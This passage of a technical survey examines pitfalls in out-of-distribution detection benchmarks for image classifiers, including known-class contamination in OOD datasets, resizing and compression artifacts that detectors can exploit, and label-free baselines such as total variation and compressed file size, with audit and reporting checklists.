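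A network can learn much more from outliers when it trains on them, because training adjusts millions of weights. OpenOOD's training outliers for the CIFAR benchmarks are called TIN-597. Zhang and colleagues built this set from the 800 ImageNet-1k classes that Tiny ImageNet doesn't use, after removing 203 related to CIFAR classes. TIN-597 shares no classes with the test outliers. But TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, so a network trained on TIN-597 could learn how Tiny ImageNet's pictures differ from CIFAR's.

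For ImageNet-200, the training outliers are the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1k. These come from the same source as the ID images, so recognising the source wouldn't help to separate the two sets. The table compares an ordinary classifier scored with MSP and one trained with Outlier Exposure.

| ID data | Near-OOD AUROC, MSP | Near-OOD AUROC, Outlier Exposure | Far-OOD AUROC, MSP | Far-OOD AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
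|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Outlier training improves near-OOD detection by seven and eight points on the CIFAR benchmarks but by only one and a half on ImageNet-200. One explanation is that the CIFAR classifiers partly learned to tell ImageNet pictures from CIFAR pictures. Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, and conclude that outlier training helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers.

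The two sets could still be similar in subject matter rather than source, since both show ordinary objects. ImageNet-200 also differs from CIFAR in number of classes and image size. The far-OOD gains on CIFAR also need another explanation, because SVHN and MNIST don't look like ImageNet. A fairer comparison would train on the same outlier classes twice, once with ImageNet images and once with images that match CIFAR's source and processing.

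### How high the scores are now

In the 2023 results from OpenOOD v1.5, the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10 among methods trained without outliers was 92.7% for the near group and 96.7% for the far group. On CIFAR-100, the highest values were 81.1% and 88.4%.

ImageNet scores have risen further since then. The table compares Zhang and colleagues' best result from 19 post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 with Rozumnyi and colleagues' best from 21 on EVA02-L.

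| OOD dataset | ResNet-50, AUROC (2023) | EVA02-L, AUROC (2026) | EVA02-L, FPR95 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 97.1% | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 93.3% | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 83.5% | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| Places | 90.9% | 94.6% | 25.3% |
| Textures | 98.0% | 94.1% | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 73.0% | 92.7% | 33.1% |

(The 2023 figure for NINCO follows from the group average. The two studies also used slightly different selections from Textures and OpenImage-O.)

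AUROC on the iNaturalist pair has almost no room left to improve. SSB-hard shows the largest gain, nearly 20 points, but its AUROC of 92.7% still comes with an FPR95 of 33.1%. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the best detector was chosen separately for each dataset, which requires knowing which test images are OOD.

Part of the rise may come from classifiers having already trained on the "new" classes. EVA02-L trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of SSB-hard's classes, before its final training on ImageNet-1k. Those classes are not among its final labels, but the network has very likely learned to tell them apart. Krumpl and colleagues warn in *ICONIC-444* that such pretraining can inflate scores on another OOD set taken from ImageNet-21k, and the same concern applies to SSB-hard. Earlier training on the classes less obviously explains the 13-point rise on NINCO, much of which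 may come from better features.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also note that even carefully cleaned OOD sets take their images from outside ImageNet-1k, which may introduce a change in appearance that a detector can exploit. Their dataset avoids this by using 655 images from the ImageNet validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. With EVA02-L, the best detector accepted 65% of them as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold. This poor result could be due to the shared source, or to the 358 images that show close relatives of the class the original annotators mistook them for, since those classes are unusually hard to separate.

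### The same pairs with 56 classifiers

A score on a standard pair also depends on how the classifier was trained. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained only on ImageNet-1k. Some models were trained on altered or blended images, some on images designed to fool them, some with contrastive methods, and some with recent recipes for high accuracy. The eight OOD sets were OpenOOD's near and far groups, an "extreme" group of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a set of synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failure.

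Across the 56 models, detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. Above that, detection tended to get slightly worse. The most accurate model, at 80.9%, had an average AUROC of 74.3%, while a model with 77.6% accuracy averaged 89.7%.

The authors then divided the variation in AUROC among its possible causes. The group of OOD datasets accounted for 34% of it, and the combination of classifier and detector for another 21%. The choice of detector alone accounted for only 7%. When they left out the near group, the OOD group's share fell to about 7% and the combination's share rose to about a third. The ranking of detectors on one classifier may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on another.

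On the iNaturalist pair, for example, a detector that uses the largest logit had an FPR95 of 30.6% with the original ResNet-50 and 77.5% with the most accurate model. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing a score, went from 16.8% to 88.6%. The most accurate model's training recipe included blending pairs of images, which compressed the network's features and removed the pattern of activations that ReAct relies on.

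The ID and OOD images were the same in every test, so any difference in source or processing was available to every detector. A detector can use such a difference only if the classifier's features preserve it. The handwritten digits in the extreme group differ from ImageNet photographs in almost every respect, yet results varied more across the 56 models on that group than on the near group. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the last layer may lose some of the simple information that distinguishes the digits from the photographs. GRAM, a detector that also uses earlier layers, was more consistent on these images.

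They also checked whether the detectors were mostly recognising the classifier's mistakes. MSP separated correctly classified ID images from outliers with an average AUROC of 90.7%, but the figure fell to 67.7% for misclassified ID images. For GRAM, both figures were about 89.7%. MSP's score on a standard pair therefore depends partly on how often the classifier is right about the ID images. GRAM's depends on some other difference between the two datasets, which could be the new classes or the way the pictures look.

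## Checking the outlier images for known classes

The standard recipe chooses OOD datasets by their class names, which is a weak check for known classes. Places365 has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet-1k has one called "hay", so a photograph of a hayfield can be labelled OOD even though it shows one of the classifier's classes. The presence of ID classes among images labelled OOD is called contamination.

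*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) distinguishes two forms of contamination. In categorical contamination, a whole class of the OOD dataset coincides with an ID class or falls under it. Hayfield is one example. Another comes from Species, a set of wildlife photographs whose fungi group largely coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom". In incidental contamination, the class is new but the picture happens to include a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate next to a table knife. The "striped" class of Textures, for instance, often shows zebras.

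Under their strict definition, an image is OOD only if no ID object appears anywhere in it, even in the background. In one of their examples, a photograph of a flying fox, which is a new class, counts as ID because there are oranges behind it, and oranges are an ImageNet class. A wildlife project would probably want the detector to flag that image as OOD. The amount of incidental contamination in a dataset therefore depends on whether the detector is supposed to judge the whole picture or its main subject. Leaving such pictures out of the test avoids having to choose between the two.

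### The audit, and what a perfect detector would score

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet-1k. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. More than half of the images from Places and Species showed an ID object, compared with 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants and 4.9% of OpenImage-O. With samples of this size, the figure for Places could be off by about five percentage points either way.

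The 50 Places categories, which include hayfield, cornfield and lagoon, were chosen because they were supposed to be absent from ImageNet-1k. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) still describes its 50 Places categories as not present in ImageNet-1k. Even researchers who take the audit seriously can report its results inconsistently. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) put the overlap of OpenImage-O at 20%, but elsewhere they say it has no significant overlap.

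Contamination limits the score that a perfect detector can reach. Suppose half of the "OOD" images really show known classes, and the detector gives every new-class image a higher OOD score than any known-class image. When we pair an ID image with a new-class image, the order is always right. When we pair an ID image with a mislabelled one, both are known, so the order is right half the time. The AUROC is therefore

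½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

If half of the OOD images are mislabelled and actually show known classes, even a perfect detector has an FPR95 of 47.5%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it rejects all the new-class images but accepts 95% of the mislabelled ones. In general, if a share c of the OOD set is mislabelled, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 − c/2 and an FPR95 of 0.95c.

The table applies this to the audited datasets. Its last column gives the best AUROC that Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained with EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier they tested.

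| OOD dataset | Images showing a known class | AUROC of a perfect detector | Best AUROC with EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 94.6% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% | 88.4% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 73.3% | 92.1% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 94.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Every real score is higher than the "perfect" one. This is possible because the calculation assumes that mislabelled images get the same scores as ordinary ID images, and evidently they don't. On Places, even a detector that ranked every truly new image correctly would have to give the mislabelled images a higher OOD score than ordinary ID images in about 91% of pairs to reach 94.6%. The benchmark counts those rankings as correct, although they are mistakes if the goal is to detect new classes.

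There are several possible reasons for this. The known object may be small or half hidden. The auditors may have interpreted a class more broadly than the classifier's training photographs support, for example by counting a lagoon as a seashore. Or the detector may respond to something that Places images share regardless of what they show, which would be a cue unrelated to the label. We can't tell which from these scores.

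### What cleaning changed

Detectors tend to score mislabelled outlier images as more familiar than truly new ones, so removing the mislabelled images improves the results. Bitterwolf and colleagues scored the same samples before and after cleaning, using one vision transformer. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained a known object.

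Contamination can also favour the weaker of two classifiers. In one picture of an empty desert road, the vision transformer confidently recognised a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 recognised nothing with confidence, so the benchmark credited it with rejecting the image.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean test set called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They first used dictionary definitions, species taxonomies and Wikipedia to choose classes that were new under every reading of the ImageNet class names. The northern elephant seal qualified because, unlike a sea lion, it has no visible ears. They then checked every image themselves and removed any that were unclear, showed even part of a known object, or didn't show the new class, such as pictures of animal tracks. That left 5,879 images in 64 classes.

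Some rankings changed on NINCO. For one vision transformer, Mahalanobis replaced ViM as the best method, and the relative Mahalanobis variant rose from sixth place to second. This is weaker evidence about contamination than the comparison before and after cleaning, because NINCO's classes also differ from those in the older datasets.

### Sorting images by what they show

Known-class images can also be useful in a test if they are labeled correctly. CIFAR-10 has one cat class and one dog class. Tiny ImageNet has three classes of cat (tabby, Egyptian and Persian) and six breeds of dog, including the golden retriever and the Chihuahua. The usual pairing requires a detector to accept dogs from CIFAR-10 and flag dogs from Tiny ImageNet.

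In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead assigned images to the ID or OOD side by what they show, regardless of which dataset they came from. They first moved whole classes to the ID side, then searched the remaining images for known objects under unrelated labels. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they moved 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images and 1,305 of 36,500 from Places365, but only two from LSUN and none from SVHN, Textures or CIFAR-100.

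Moving one in eight Tiny ImageNet images to the ID set made scores on this pair much worse. ODIN's FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 55.0%, and the energy score's rose from 1.56% to 50.6%. The ID set now has 11,207 images, and the threshold must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. Suppose a detector ranks every CIFAR image as more familiar than any Tiny ImageNet image. After accepting all 10,000 CIFAR images, it must still accept 647 of the 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images that show cats, dogs and other known classes, which is 54%. If it can't distinguish these from the rest of Tiny ImageNet, it will also accept about 54% of the images from new classes. ODIN and the energy score come close to this rate, as we would expect if they were separating the datasets and not the classes.

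The AUROC figures fit less well. The same imaginary detector would have an AUROC of 94.6%. Relabelling these images could lower ODIN's AUROC from the original 99.8% to about 89.0% at worst, but the reported figure is 88.8%. Something else probably changed between the two tests, perhaps the resizing method, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of relabelling alone.

Later methods did better on the new benchmark. Yang and colleagues trained a network with extra unlabelled images from Tiny ImageNet and got an average FPR95 of 36.2% over the six CIFAR-10 test sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports 8.5%.

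### A checking procedure

The following steps combine what worked in these projects.

1. Write down what counts as a known object, including whether the background matters, and read each ID class as broadly as its name allows. The scientific name attached to ImageNet's orangutan class covers only the Bornean species, but Bitterwolf and colleagues also ruled out Sumatran orangutans, because the word "orangutan" fits both.
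2. Compare the classes in a hierarchy such as WordNet. Drop any candidate that is the same as an ID class, above it or below it. "Frozen dessert" has to go if ice cream is an ID class. Then read through the remaining names, because hierarchies have gaps. In the *ImageNet-OOD* paper, Yang and colleagues point out that WordNet doesn't list cattle under "herbivore", and that a viola and a violin are separate classes but look almost identical in photographs.
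3. Show the reviewer the closest ID classes for each remaining image, with example pictures, since it is hard to keep 1,000 classes in mind. Bitterwolf and colleagues displayed a classifier's top five guesses. Rozumnyi and colleagues added classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the image's original label.
4. Have people inspect every image, even if its labels look safe. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found the same fault in tests for object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Dining tables, a known class, appeared in pictures whose labels mentioned only the cutlery, glasses and food.
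5. Use two independent reviewers and a third for disagreements. Of 474 ImageNet images that an earlier project had marked as showing no ImageNet class, Rozumnyi and colleagues found a known object in 197, or 42%.
6. Decide in advance what to do with unclear cases, and publish how many there were. Rozumnyi and colleagues excluded 980 of the 2,597 images they reviewed. This makes the labels more reliable but may remove some of the hardest images.
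7. If the dataset is too big to check completely, check a random sample and report the contaminated share. Finding no known objects in 400 images would still be compatible with contamination of up to about 0.7%.

Even careful researchers can disagree about unclear cases. Yang, Wang and colleagues treat every CIFAR-100 class as new relative to CIFAR-10, whereas *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) left out the classes that seemed too similar and kept 74 of the 100.

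Contamination is easier to avoid in newly collected photographs. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl and colleagues ran items through an industrial sorting machine one class at a time and cleaned the machine after each run.

The procedure may miss the fault that Balachandran found, where a class labelled OOD was still in the data used to fit the detector, because finding it requires checking the training data. The fault seems rare in separate-dataset benchmarks, though. Its warning sign is that a classifier trained with the OOD labels separates the two sets almost perfectly while every ordinary detector stays below an AUROC of 65%. Among 24 standard pairs, Balachandran saw this pattern only for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and attributes it to the difficulty of that pair.

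### Why a clean set can still be easy to separate

Checking for known classes controls which objects are in the pictures, but it leaves the other differences between the datasets in place.

Suppose we test two hypothetical detectors on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from another dataset, half of which show known classes. One detector recognises new classes perfectly and ignores everything else, while the other recognises only which dataset an image came from.

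| Treatment of the known-class images | New-class detector: AUROC | New-class detector: FPR95 | Source detector: AUROC | Source detector: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them labelled OOD | 75% | 47.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove them | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Move them to the ID side | 100% | 0% | 83% | 85% |

On the contaminated set, the source detector scores higher than the new-class detector even though it uses no class information. Removing the images of known classes raises the new-class detector to the same perfect score but doesn't lower the source detector's. The source detector's score falls only when those images are moved to the in-distribution side, which requires the other dataset to contain known classes. SVHN has none of CIFAR-10's classes, so the source detector would still score 100% on that pair.

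NINCO removes known-class images, but its remaining images may still differ from ImageNet's in ways unrelated to the label. More than half of its classes come from iNaturalist, directly or through Species, while ImageNet's photographs come from general web searches. Yang and colleagues raise this concern about both NINCO and OpenImage-O in the *ImageNet-OOD* paper, and took their own new classes from ImageNet-21k for that reason. Any such cues in NINCO aren't always strong enough to decide the result. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on it still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions.

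## Measuring how easily the two datasets separate without labels

A score that uses no information about classes should do little better than chance on a test of new classes. When such a score does well, the ID and OOD images differ in some simple respect, and a detector could get a high AUROC from that difference alone. These scores are easy to compute because they need no labels and often no neural network.

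### A score that measures only smoothness

One of the simplest comes from an appendix by Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*. They noticed that the resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet from the ODIN experiments contain artificial noise, which they blamed on a faulty resizing step. To show how much this matters, they used total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

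TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j.

Their smoothness score is the gap between an image's total variation and the average over the M training images:

s(x) = |TV(x) − (1/M) Σₘ TV(xₘ)|

A row of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a total variation of 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. The row 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 has a total variation of 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. If the training average is 0.05, the two rows score 0.02 and 0.22, so the second looks more out-of-distribution. A flat row scores 0.05, because the score is the distance from the average in either direction and so also rises for unusually smooth images.

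With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the score gave these results:

| OOD dataset | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 95.7% |
| ImageNet, resized | 90.5% |
| SVHN | 85.9% |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.1% |

Tack and colleagues made the FIX sets as replacements, using a better resizing function. They took 1,000 photographs from each of ten LSUN classes, and 10,000 from a 30-class subset of ImageNet after dropping four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as ambulances. The new sets therefore differ from the old ones in their photographs as well as their resizing. But both versions of LSUN show the same kinds of indoor and outdoor scenes, so the change in resizing most likely caused the AUROC to fall from 95.7% to below chance.

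SVHN also has a high score, probably because house numbers tend to have plain backgrounds. Cues unrelated to the label can be present even when the images were prepared correctly.

### How careless resizing leaves a trace

Suppose we shrink a photograph from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32, the size of a CIFAR image.

1. Each pixel of the small image has to represent a block of 8 × 8 = 64 original pixels.
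2. A careful method blurs the photograph first, so that each new pixel is a weighted average over roughly its whole block. Detail too fine for the small image disappears.
3. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps one pixel from each block and throws away the other 63.
4. Fine detail then turns into false coarse detail, which is called aliasing. A wire one pixel wide either vanishes or comes out eight times too thick. In a patch of grass, the surviving pixel may come from a bright blade or a dark gap, so neighbouring pixels in the small image differ sharply.

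Total variation detects this because it measures differences between neighbouring pixels. If the pixels in the grass vary independently with variance σ², two neighbouring pixels in the image shrunk without averaging have an expected squared difference of 2σ². Averaging each block of 64 pixels first reduces this to 2σ²/64. Real pixels resemble their neighbours, so the true ratio is less than 64, but it can still be large.

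Resizing methods with the same name can work differently in different libraries. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the default "bilinear" resizing in several common libraries blends only the few pixels closest to each sampling point, however much the image shrinks. This leaves out most of a 64-pixel block. The Pillow library widens its filter to match the amount of shrinking, which largely prevents aliasing.

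These traces also affect a classifier's features. Parmar and Zhu's team shrank one set of real face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels a side with different methods. They compared the results using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is computed from the features of Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and is zero for identical sets. Compared with Pillow's bicubic method, Pillow's bilinear method gave an FID of 0.64, the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions about 4.3, and nearest-neighbour resizing 7.4. Faces from the image generator StyleGAN2 had an FID of only 2.98 from the real ones when both were resized with Pillow's bicubic method, so switching library changed the FID more than replacing real photographs with generated ones.

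File compression has a similar effect. Saving 256 × 256 faces as JPEGs at Pillow's default quality gave an FID of about 21, although people can hardly see the difference. Parmar and colleagues also found that compression mattered more for smaller images. A benchmark that stores its shrunken OOD images as JPEGs but leaves its ID images uncompressed would add this kind of cue.

### Changing only the resizing method

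Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, tested how the choice of resizing method affects out-of-distribution detectors. They shrank the same 10,000 LSUN photographs with four of Pillow's methods and ran the same CIFAR classifiers on each version. The table shows FPR95, the share of LSUN images that each detector wrongly accepted. AMP, their own detector, measures how much a network's predictions for an image vary when the image is given as its difference from various training images.

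| ID data and detector | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, GRAM | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10, AMP | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100, MSP | 69.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 52.4% | 84.9% | 83.3% | 81.4% |
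| CIFAR-100, GRAM | 38.7% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100, AMP | 51.1% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 71.8% |

GRAM seemed to have nearly solved the CIFAR-10 test when images were resized with nearest-neighbour, but it came last of the four detectors when they were resized with bicubic. The photographs, their classes and the classifier were the same each time, so aliasing must account for the change. The three resizing methods that blur before shrinking gave similar results.

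This is stronger evidence than a high smoothness score because it shows that detectors respond to the cue, though to different degrees. On CIFAR-10, aliasing lowered MSP's error rate by only about four to six points, whereas GRAM, which also uses the network's early layers, depended almost entirely on aliasing.

### Pixel values and edges

Ahmed and Courville tried a baseline that models only pixel values. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the CIFAR-10 pixels in each colour channel, then flagged images whose pixels were unlikely under it.

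They reported average precision instead of AUROC. To compute it, we go down the ranking from most to least suspicious, record at each true OOD image what share of the images so far are OOD, and average those shares. A random ranking has an average precision of about the share of OOD images in the whole test, which is 50% if the two sets are the same size.

| OOD images, with CIFAR-10 as ID data | Average precision |
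|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN, another set of scenes | 99.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |

A baseline that fails to separate two datasets rules out only the cue it measures. The cropped LSUN images are mostly patches of uniform colour and texture, and a person would find them the easiest to tell from CIFAR-10, yet the pixel model did badly on them. When Ahmed and Courville instead measured the strength of the edges in each image, average precision rose to about 87.5%.

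They also held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated it as OOD. The pixel model's average precision fell to 11.2%, barely above the 10% or so that a random ranking scores when one class in ten is held out. It had learned almost nothing that separates one CIFAR-10 class from the rest.

### Why house numbers got higher likelihoods than the training images

The cropped LSUN result has a better-known counterpart in generative models. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a model that computes an exact density for each image, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each of an image's 3,072 colour values, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per value, while SVHN's house numbers, which are unlike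 anything in the training set, averaged only 2.389, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image.

The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and when the training images were of clothing and the test images were of handwritten digits. But in the reverse direction, a model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods.

A one-dimensional example shows how a good model can do this. Suppose the training values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned it perfectly. On new data with the same mean and variance v, the average log density is

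−½ log(2π) − v/2.

This increases as v shrinks, so data clustered near the middle score higher than the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a simplified version of Glow. In their result, the gap depends on the means and variances of the two datasets and on the curvature of the model's density. SVHN's colour values fall within the range of CIFAR-10's and vary less.

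Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed an explanation based on how simple the images are. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, then enlarged them back to full size. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, although none of the images depicted anything. They then losslessly compressed images from many datasets, using formats such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log likelihood was below −0.9. An image's file size would therefore have performed almost the same as the model as a detector.

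Their correction subtracts the compressed length L(x), also in bits per colour value, from the number of bits that the model needs:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A compressor is a crude model of images in general, one that gives x a probability of 2 to the power of −L(x). S(x) is therefore the logarithm of a ratio between two densities. The density model of the ID data provides only the denominator, and the compressor provides the numerator. The table gives AUROC for Glow and for PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel.

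| Images compared with the CIFAR-10 training set | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The correction repaired the result on simple images, which supports the explanation. It did much less for CIFAR-100, where the classes are new but the pictures are about as complex as before. Serrà and colleagues used training images as their ID data, and Glow's corrected score separated these from unseen images of the same ten classes with an AUROC of 61.8% (last row). Some of the 73.6% on CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect only that Glow wasn't trained on those images.

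An AUROC of 8.3% also suggests a problem with the benchmark, because reversing the ranking turns it into 91.7%. A rule that flags images with *high* likelihood would therefore separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN quite well. Since likelihood correlates with file size, a rule that flags small PNG files should do nearly as well.

### Naming the dataset

A more direct way to measure separability is to train a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) traces the idea to Torralba and Efros, who called it "Name That Dataset" in 2011. They trained a simple classifier on hand-designed image descriptors from 12 datasets, and it did far better than chance. They attributed this to differences in scene content, photographic style and framing.

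*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the experiment with modern networks and large, varied collections from the web. The networks identified which dataset an image came from with above 80% accuracy for most combinations of datasets. On YFCC, CC and DataComp, accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To check whether the networks were just memorising images, Liu and He also divided a single dataset at random into several pretend ones with no real differences to learn.

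Twenty experts given the three-way task averaged 45.4%, while a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, took this as a hint that the networks were using something people don't notice. They found that the photographs in the three collections had different original sizes. Networks need inputs of one size, so small photographs are enlarged and big ones are shrunk, and enlarging leaves different marks on an image than shrinking does.

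In the most striking of three experiments on this idea, they resized each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, then back to its original size, and subtracted the original. Networks trained only on these residuals identified the source with 88.5% to 89.4% accuracy, compared with 84.2% to 86.5% for the same networks trained on the photographs.

The residuals still show the outlines of objects, however, because shrinking a photograph removes its fine detail. Saleknia and Sabokrou also tested networks trained on real photographs with artificial textures, which show no objects. When given 1,000 textures measuring 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 × 640, a size common in CC, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC. The original size must therefore have influenced the answer. Shrinking every photograph to 112 pixels before enlarging it to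 224 lowered accuracy to between 68% and 72%, though some of that drop could come from losing useful detail as well as from hiding the original size.

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ little in content. Their main evidence is that when they sorted image features into three clusters without using source labels, the clusters matched the true sources for only 47% of images. This does not prove their conclusion, because clustering follows the largest differences among images, and two collections can differ consistently in something smaller. The correctly clustered images did differ in subject, with people and indoor scenes in CC, products in DataComp, and outdoor views in YFCC.

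Another drawback of using dataset classification on an OOD benchmark is that the network can rely on differences in class. For example, it can tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN by recognising digits. To isolate non-label cues, the experimenter needs either inputs that hide the class or images of the same classes from both datasets.

### When a detector learns to name the dataset

A detector fitted on OOD images can learn to identify the dataset they came from. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted scores on half of an OOD dataset and tested them on the other half, then repeated the test with scores fitted only on the other OOD datasets. For a linear score on the classifier's features, average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet and from 94.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100. A score that used no OOD images reached 80.8% on CIFAR-100, so fitting on the other OOD datasets made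 detection worse there.

They explain the loss with geometry. Let Δ be the shift from the average ID features to the average features of the target OOD dataset, measured relative to the spread of the features. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. A linear score fitted on the target separates it from the ID data by ‖Δ‖, and one fitted on the others separates it by ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is therefore

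‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

On ImageNet, the length averaged 3.55 and the cosine about 0.49, so the two separations are 3.55 and about 1.74 (the length times the cosine). Converting them to AUROC with Φ(d/√2) gives roughly 99% and 89%, close to the measured values.

"Dataset identity" here includes which known classes an OOD dataset resembles, as well as how its files were processed. On ImageNet, the loss averaged 8.3 points when a score could use an image's distance to each named class, but 3.1 points when the same distances were sorted by size, which hides the class each one belongs to. The fitted scores were therefore partly learning this resemblance. Choosing one constant on a separate validation dataset, as OpenOOD does, caused no measurable loss.

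### An available shortcut may go unused

Separability shows that a shortcut exists, but detectors don't always use it. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes a test set of 10,000 images, each a single flat colour. Every image has a total variation of zero, so a one-line rule would catch them all. With one CIFAR-100 classifier, MSP had an AUROC of 62.7% on these images and ODIN had 51.2%, which is about chance. A detector that also used the network's intermediate layers reached 96.7%.

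The classifier's last layer may have lost the information, as Krumpl and colleagues suggested for handwritten digits. A detector can therefore fail to use a cue, so changing the resizing method is more informative than any baseline. It alters the cue without changing the detector.

A baseline that separates two datasets poorly does not show that the benchmark is free of cues unrelated to the label. For example, the smoothness score is near chance on CIFAR-100, but the two datasets in that pair could still differ in colour, framing or background.

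### Reporting a label-free baseline

A benchmark paper could cover most of this with a few additions to its results.

1. State the original size and file format of each dataset, along with the resizing library, method and settings. Blur before shrinking, and store the results without lossy compression.
2. Compute several label-free scores, such as total variation, compressed file size and a model of pixel values. Fit them on ID training images only. A network with random weights can supply another.
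3. Give their AUROC for each OOD dataset separately, beside the detector's. Treat values far below 50% as seriously as values far above it.
4. Run the same scores on unseen ID images against other ID images. The result should be close to 50%.
5. Resize the OOD images with a second method and report how much the detector's score changes.
6. If any part of the detector was fitted on OOD images, add its AUROC on a dataset left out of the fitting entirely.

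The third step might look like this for CIFAR-10. The smoothness figures come from Tack and colleagues, and the energy figures come from Anirudh and Thiagarajan, who used a different network for the CIFAR-100 row.

| OOD dataset | Smoothness score, AUROC | Energy score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 95.7% | 94.2% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 88.4% |

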